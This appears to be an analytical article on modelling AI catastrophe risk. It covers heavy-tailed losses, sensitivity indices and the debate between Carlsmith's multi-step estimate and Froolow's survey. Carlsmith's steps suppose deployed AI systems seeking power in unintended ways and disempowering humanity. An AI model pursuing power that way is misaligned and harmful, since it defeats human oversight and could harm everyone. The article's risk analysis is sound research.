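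In another approach, probabilistic risk assessment for AI, assessors place each harm in severity and likelihood bands that span orders of magnitude, instead of assigning precise numbers. Rating severity and likelihood separately prevents a rare catastrophe from being hidden by an average. But if each band covers a factor of ten, two risks in the same pair of bands can differ almost a hundredfold in expected harm.

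The workshop report notes that many models may give only a lower bound on total risk, because they cover a small part of what could go wrong. Jackson and colleagues argue that lower bounds may be enough to decide which risks to reduce first, while thresholds may require upper bounds. But if one risk is at least 5 and another is at least 3, the second may still be larger. Lower bounds rank risks correctly only if the missing parts are small or similar in size, which is doubtful when rare outcomes supply most of the expected loss.

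Jackson and colleagues call sensitivity analysis a promising way to check models that nobody can test against real catastrophes. They reason that errors in a parameter may matter less if varying it widely barely changes the output. The result depends on how the analyst measures the change. In the earlier four-input model, each of the three causes of the catastrophe had a delta of 0.0018, so an analyst who applied this rule with delta would stop checking them.

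They also suggest comparing several models and trusting a ranking more when the models produce the same one. Such agreement is reassuring when the models differ in the assumptions that matter. Two models that both use bounded damage distributions could rank the same factor first and both be wrong about the tail.

According to Jackson and colleagues, the December 2025 review *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* calls for deterministic guarantees against categorically unacceptable events and probabilistic assessment of other risks. A guarantee that an event cannot happen would remove the need to estimate its tail. But Jackson and colleagues point out that AI systems operate in open-ended settings where many failures are hard to list in advance, which would make such guarantees hard to give.

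### Are AI losses heavy-tailed?

Murray and colleagues expect the damage per cyber attack to have a heavy tail and warn that, if it does, their method is likely to underestimate total risk. One reason to expect a heavy tail is that a single phishing campaign can reach thousands of targets, so one success against a common weakness could cause many losses at once. Another is that if AI improves every stage of an attack together, the attacks that used to be hardest may become feasible at about the same time. Carpenter and colleagues add that people tend to treat the worst event so far as the worst possible, an error that the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

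These arguments make very large losses plausible, but they don't establish a power law or a particular tail index. Losses from a weakness shared by thousands of companies cannot exceed the total those companies have to lose. Multiplying many independent factors tends to produce a distribution close to lognormal, for which variance-based indices still exist.

The data are not yet good enough to settle the question. Carpenter and colleagues say the variances and tails of losses from AI-enabled pathogens, infrastructure failures and military escalation are unknown. Cyber attacks are better documented, but Jackson and colleagues report that damage estimates vary widely between sources and that vulnerability databases typically do not record whether AI was involved.

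Selective reporting can also distort the tail index. Murray and colleagues note that victims sometimes hide attacks to protect their reputations. Suppose large losses are harder to hide, and the chance that a loss becomes public is proportional to the square root of its size. Over the range where this holds, losses with a true tail index of 2 would appear to have an index of 1.5, which implies a much heavier tail. If large companies were better than small ones at hiding their losses, the tail would instead appear too light.

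Even a complete record of AI incidents would need many large losses to estimate the tail index precisely. If losses above some level follow a Pareto distribution exactly, the standard error of the estimated index is about the index divided by the square root of the number of losses above that level. Distinguishing an index of 1.5 from 2, where the variance becomes infinite, takes about 36 such losses if the gap must be two standard errors. Distinguishing 1.1 from 1, where the mean becomes infinite, takes about 480. If only the largest 5% of incidents follow the power law, 480 losses require nearly 10,000 comparable incidents, and AI systems and the defences against them would have to stay much the same while those incidents accumulated.

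An analyst who needs a ranking sooner can treat the tail index as an uncertain input and repeat the analysis across its plausible range. If that range includes values of 1 or below, the ranking should use the probability of exceeding a chosen loss, because the expected loss is infinite at those values.

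## Ranking inputs when catastrophe is a product of uncertain probabilities

Many estimates of AI catastrophe contain no loss distribution. The analyst lists steps that must all happen before a catastrophe, gives each step a probability given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies these probabilities. Sensitivity measures can still disagree about which step matters most, even though the variance of the result is finite.

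### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be.

| Step, given the earlier ones | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build AI systems that make plans, understand power and outperform people at tasks that confer it | 65% |
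| There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

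The product is about 5%. Carlsmith described this figure as highly unstable and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10%. Raising the two 40% steps to 56% would roughly double the original estimate.

Froolow (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, searched online forums for models that assign a probability to each step toward catastrophe. The search found eleven: Carlsmith's model and ten reviews of it in which the reviewers gave their own probabilities without significantly revising the steps.

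### Sobol indices of a product

To rank the steps, the analyst treats each step's probability as an uncertain input. Its possible values are the estimates the analyst might reach after further research, and its mean is the current estimate.

Let Y be the product of independent inputs X₁ to Xₙ. The squared coefficient of variation of an input, cᵢ², is its variance divided by the square of its mean. The mean of Xᵢ² is then the squared mean of Xᵢ times 1 + cᵢ². Independence allows the analyst to multiply these averages, so if μ is the mean of Y,

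Var(Y) = μ² × (V − 1), where V = (1 + c₁²) × (1 + c₂²) × … × (1 + cₙ²)

Learning Xᵢ alone changes the expected product in proportion to Xᵢ, so the variance of E[Y | Xᵢ] is μ²cᵢ². Learning every input except Xᵢ gives a conditional mean with variance μ² × (V / (1 + cᵢ²) − 1). Dividing by Var(Y) gives the two indices:

Sᵢ = cᵢ² / (V − 1)

STᵢ = ( V / (V − 1) ) × cᵢ² / (1 + cᵢ²)

First-order and total-order indices both increase with cᵢ², so they always rank the factors in a product of independent factors in the same order. An analyst can find that order from the cᵢ values without running a simulation.

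When the inputs are probabilities, their means limit these indices. A probability with mean p has a variance of at most p(1 − p), so its squared coefficient of variation is at most (1 − p)/p. This limit is 1.5 for Carlsmith's 40% steps, 0.25 for the 80% step and 0.05 for the 95% step. Steps that already seem likely contribute little to the variance of the product because further research cannot raise their probabilities much.

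The logarithm of the product has no such limit. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the last step's probability is 1 and a 5% chance that it is one in a million. Its mean is still 95% and its squared coefficient of variation is only 0.05, but the variance of its natural logarithm is 9, so the step could easily rank first on a logarithmic scale.

### Negligible risk and large risk

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is A × B, with A and B independent. A is 0.5 with probability 90% and 0.0005 otherwise. B is 0.01 with probability 90% and 0.2 otherwise.

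| A | B | Chance of this combination | Risk of catastrophe | Share of the average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 81% | 0.5% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 9% | 10% | 69% |
| 0.0005 | 0.01 | 9% | 0.0005% | under 0.01% |
| 0.0005 | 0.2 | 1% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The average risk is 1.3%. The squared coefficients of variation are 0.11 for A and 3.86 for B, which give the Sobol indices in the next table. On the logarithmic scale, the variances are 0.09 × (ln 1,000)² = 4.29 for A and 0.09 × (ln 20)² = 0.81 for B, so A accounts for 84% of the total variance.

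| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| Total-order index | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| Either index, logarithm of the risk | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Delta | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| PAWN (mean) | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Target delta, risk above 5% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Target delta, risk below 0.1% | 0.90 | 0 |

Delta ranks the two inputs equally. Each has one value with a 90% chance and another with a 10% chance, and the four combinations give four different risks. Learning that an input has its common value therefore shifts 10% of the probability, and learning that it has its rare value shifts 90%. Delta is the average shift, which is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 for both inputs.

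The target deltas show why taking logarithms reverses the Sobol ranking. A determines whether the risk is negligible, because the risk falls below 0.1% only when A takes its low value. Whether the risk is large depends mostly on B. A risk above 5% also requires A to be 0.5, but A has a 90% chance of taking that value.

Another weakness of the logarithmic ranking is that it depends on whether the analyst reports the probability of catastrophe, AB, or the probability of survival, 1 − AB. The ordinary Sobol indices are the same for both, because one is a linear function of the other. But when the risk is small, the logarithm of the survival probability is almost exactly −AB, so B accounts for 88% of its variance and A for 3%, whereas A ranks first for the logarithm of AB.

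### Froolow's argument for a lower estimate

Froolow wrote the essay for a competition run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker. The fund put the probability of catastrophe, given that advanced AI is invented, at 15% and said that an estimate below 3% would greatly change its priorities. The argument for such an estimate has five premises:

1. This kind of catastrophe requires every step to happen, so its probability is a product.
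2. People are uncertain about the probabilities of the steps, sometimes by a factor of ten or more, so a distribution should replace each single figure.
3. The answers of people who follow AI risk can serve as that distribution.
4. High answers cannot make up for low ones, because no probability exceeds 1. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% have a product of 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% leaves it there.
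5. Most combinations of answers therefore have a low product, so the true risk is probably low.

Froolow surveyed 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The steps resembled Carlsmith's, but Froolow assumed that the AI had been invented and added a step to exclude deliberate misuse. The average answers ranged from 57% for the disempowerment step to 97% for the incentives step, and their product was 18.7%. For the self-described experts, the product was 29.6%, mainly because their average for the disempowerment step was 76%.

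Froolow created each simulated forecast by drawing one answer at random for each step and multiplying the draws. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method in 2018 to study why humanity has seen no sign of other civilisations. Slightly more than half of Froolow's 5,000 simulated forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were above 50%.

The headline estimate was 1.6%, based on the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, the analyst converts each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), averages the logarithms, and converts the result back to a probability. The arithmetic mean of the same forecasts was 9.65%.

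### Which average to act on

Critics replied that people should base decisions on the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. One proposed a game in which the player tosses two coins and wins if both land heads. The first coin is fair. The second is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of landing heads, so the probability of winning is either 1% or 49%. The average is 25%, and over many such games the player would win about a quarter. A bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss therefore gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a winning probability of only 9%, and a player who relied on it would refuse the bet.

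When inputs are independent, the average of their product equals the product of their averages. Adding uncertainty around each step therefore leaves the overall probability unchanged, as long as each step's average stays the same. Froolow's survey data confirm this.

| Calculation from the survey answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Average each step by geometric mean of odds, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Average each step by arithmetic mean, then multiply | 9.7% |
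| Multiply random combinations, then take the arithmetic mean | 9.65% |
| Multiply random combinations, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |

The simulation changed the arithmetic result only from 9.7% to 9.65%. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from the choice of average and the stage at which Froolow applied it, so it is not evidence that earlier forecasters overlooked uncertainty. The respondents' direct estimates of the overall probability averaged 23.2%, about ten times the last figure in the table. Missing answers may explain part of that gap.

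One of Froolow's two main replies was that the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default for pooling forecasts, which several critics accepted. It can work well when forecasters make separate errors about the same quantity. This supports using it to pool opinions about one question, but doesn't establish what to do with the uncertainty that remains after pooling. Froolow conceded that the arithmetic mean also had a plausible defence.

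The other reply was that the distribution matters more than any average. Froolow imagined a house with a 10% chance of fire each year. A builder then says that a bad electrician may have wired it. The chance of fire is 50% if so and 1% if not. The owner should find out who did the wiring, then either replace the wiring or stop worrying. This is a good argument for research, but it does not support the 1.6% estimate, because the fair price of fire insurance still depends on the 10% until the owner finds out.

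The choice of average also changes which inputs seem important. In the A × B example, the geometric mean is 0.34% and the arithmetic mean is 1.3%. Ruling out the low value of A doubles the geometric mean but raises the arithmetic mean only to 1.45%. Ruling out the high value of B cuts the geometric mean by a quarter and the arithmetic mean by two thirds. An analyst who reports a geometric mean will therefore tend to favour research into whether some step is almost impossible.

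A few very low answers can also greatly reduce the geometric mean. When Froolow removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers for each step, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Froolow had also replaced answers of 0% with 1%, because a single zero would have made the geometric mean zero. Changing one of the 42 answers for a step from 1% to 0.01% would lower the headline estimate by about 10%, but would lower the arithmetic mean for that step by only 0.02 percentage points.

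To find which steps mattered, Froolow compared the answers that produced simulated risks below 3% with those that produced risks above 35%. This method is close to regional sensitivity analysis and suits the question better than overall variance does. Leaving aside deliberate misuse, the comparison pointed to the disempowerment step. In an earlier version of the essay, the best early sign of whether the risk is high or low was instead the difficulty of making AI systems safe. With 42 respondents, the order of the leading steps is uncertain.

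### Dependence between the factors

Froolow's random combinations also removed any correlation between one person's answers. A critic imagined two forecasters, one who gives each of six steps a probability of 10% and another who gives each step 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a simulation draws each step's probability from either forecaster at random, the average product is only 2.6%.

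The survey shows a weaker version of this effect. Keeping each person's answers together raises the arithmetic mean from 9.7% to 17.3%. Froolow found few strong correlations between the steps and judged that dependence might roughly halve the estimates. That seemed tolerable when the inputs were uncertain by a factor of ten, but a factor of two can matter to a funder with a threshold at 3%.

Carlsmith's use of conditional probabilities does not remove this problem. Conditioning accounts for dependence between the events, such as strong incentives making deployment more likely. Errors in the conditional probabilities can still go in the same direction. For example, if AI systems are harder to control than expected, several steps become more likely at once.

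A small example isolates the effect. Three factors are each 0.1 or 0.9 with equal chance.

| | Independent | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Average product | 0.125 | 0.365 |
| Chance that the product exceeds 0.5 | 12.5% | 50% |
| First-order index of each factor | 0.19 | 1 |
| Total-order index of each factor | 0.50 | 0 |

If the factors are independent, the average product is 0.5³, or 0.125. If they are perfectly correlated, the product is either 0.001 or 0.729, with an average of 0.365. Each factor has the same distribution in both cases, so dependence alone almost triples the average risk and quadruples the chance of a product above 0.5. It raises the average by 0.24, while learning the value of any one factor in the independent model would move the average by 0.10 in either direction.

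Sobol indices cannot rank the factors in the correlated case, because learning any one factor reveals the other two. Every first-order index is therefore 1 and every total-order index is 0. The analyst should instead add the shared cause, such as how hard advanced AI systems are to control, as an input and let the probabilities of the steps depend on it. The strength of the dependence can be another uncertain input. If the three factors share one value with probability w and are independent otherwise, the average product is 0.125 + 0.24w.

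Decomposition can cause errors in every step. According to *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith's framing leads people to ask whether a specific AI system will disempower humanity, when they should ask whether every developer will avoid deploying such a system. If 20 developers each have an independent 3% chance of deploying one, the chance that at least one does is 46%. The review also cites Nate Soares's argument that people are often reluctant to give very high probabilities. A forecaster who gives six steps 80% each, when 90% would be right, reports a risk of 26% instead of 53%.

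### Adding a severity term

Carlsmith's model does not need a severity term because its only outcome is an existential catastrophe. An analyst who stops at the fourth step, damage above $1 trillion, also has to consider how much higher the damage could go.

Suppose a catastrophe has probability A × B, as before, and causes a Pareto loss with minimum m and tail index α. For given values of the inputs, the probability of a loss above y is

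P(L > y) = A × B × (m / y)^α

If α is independent of A and B, this is a product of three independent terms, so the squared coefficients of variation again determine the Sobol ranking. If α is 1.5 with 90% probability and some lower value otherwise, the severity term has the same form as B, with a higher value that occurs 10% of the time. The severity term outranks A when its higher value is more than about 2.25 times its lower one, and it outranks B when that ratio exceeds 20, the ratio of B's two values (0.2 and 0.01).

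The ratio for the severity term is (y/m) raised to the difference between the two tail indices, so it grows with the threshold. For each probability, the table gives the threshold, as a multiple of the smallest catastrophe, above which the tail index ranks higher than that probability.

| Lower tail index (10% chance) | Outranks A above | Outranks B above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 3,300 | 10 trillion |
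| 1.25 | 26 | 160,000 |
| 1.1 | 7.6 | 1,800 |
| 1.0 | 5.1 | 400 |

The tail index outweighs both probabilities only at thresholds beyond the last column, and some of those are impossible because they exceed the world's population. If the smallest catastrophe kills a million people, the largest can kill only about 8,000 times as many. With that limit, a lower tail index of 1.1 outranks B for thresholds above 1.8 billion deaths, and an index of 1.25 never does.

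For expected loss, the severity term is the Pareto mean, which is 3 times the minimum when the tail index α is 1.5. The tail index outranks A if its lower value is below 1.17, and outranks B if that value is below 1.017, where the mean exceeds 60 times the minimum. As α approaches 1, the expected loss grows without limit, whereas learning every probability in the model could raise it at most 77-fold, by taking the risk from 1.3% to certainty.

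A ceiling on losses weakens this result. Lowering the tail index from 1.5 to 1.05 multiplies the average loss by 7 without a ceiling, but by only 2.8 if losses are capped at 8,000 times the minimum. For catastrophes measured in deaths, the probabilities may therefore matter more than the unbounded formula suggests.

Severity can also depend on the same causes as the probabilities. If the high value of B always coincides with a tail index of 1.1, the expected loss is 2.2 times what it would be if the two were independent.

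### Calculations for three purposes

To estimate expected loss, the analyst should simulate the inputs jointly, multiply the probabilities and the average severity in each run, and take the arithmetic mean of the results. The most direct way to rank the inputs is by how much learning each one changes expected loss on average. In the A × B example, learning A changes the risk by an average of 0.26 percentage points, and learning B changes it by 1.5 points.

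For worst-case planning, the analyst needs a threshold, such as a risk above 5% or a loss above $10 trillion, the probability of exceeding it, and the target sensitivity of each input. The calculation should include the strongest plausible dependence between inputs. The chance that six inputs all exceed their 90th percentiles is one in a million if they are independent and one in ten if they are perfectly correlated, so setting every input to its 90th percentile does not describe a consistent bad case.

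When inputs are ranked to choose research, the ranking depends on the decision. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and a precaution could rule it out. If the average risk is 1.3%, the precaution is worth up to $130 billion.

| Cost of the precaution | Decision without research | Value of learning A | Value of learning B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | buy | $1 billion | 0 |
| $300 billion | do not buy | 0 | $60 billion |

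When the precaution is cheap, at $10 billion, new information is useful only if it shows that the risk is negligible and the money can be saved. Learning A can show this. Learning B would not change the decision, because the expected loss is $45 billion even at B's low value. When the precaution is expensive, the useful finding is that the risk is large, and only learning B can show that. The two inputs are equally valuable when the precaution costs about $51 billion.

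Froolow's case for finding out whether the risk is low is therefore strongest when society would otherwise pay for precautions it may not need. If society would otherwise do too little, research should focus on the inputs that could show the risk is high. In both cases, the analyst should subtract the cost of the research and allow for the chance that it is inconclusive.
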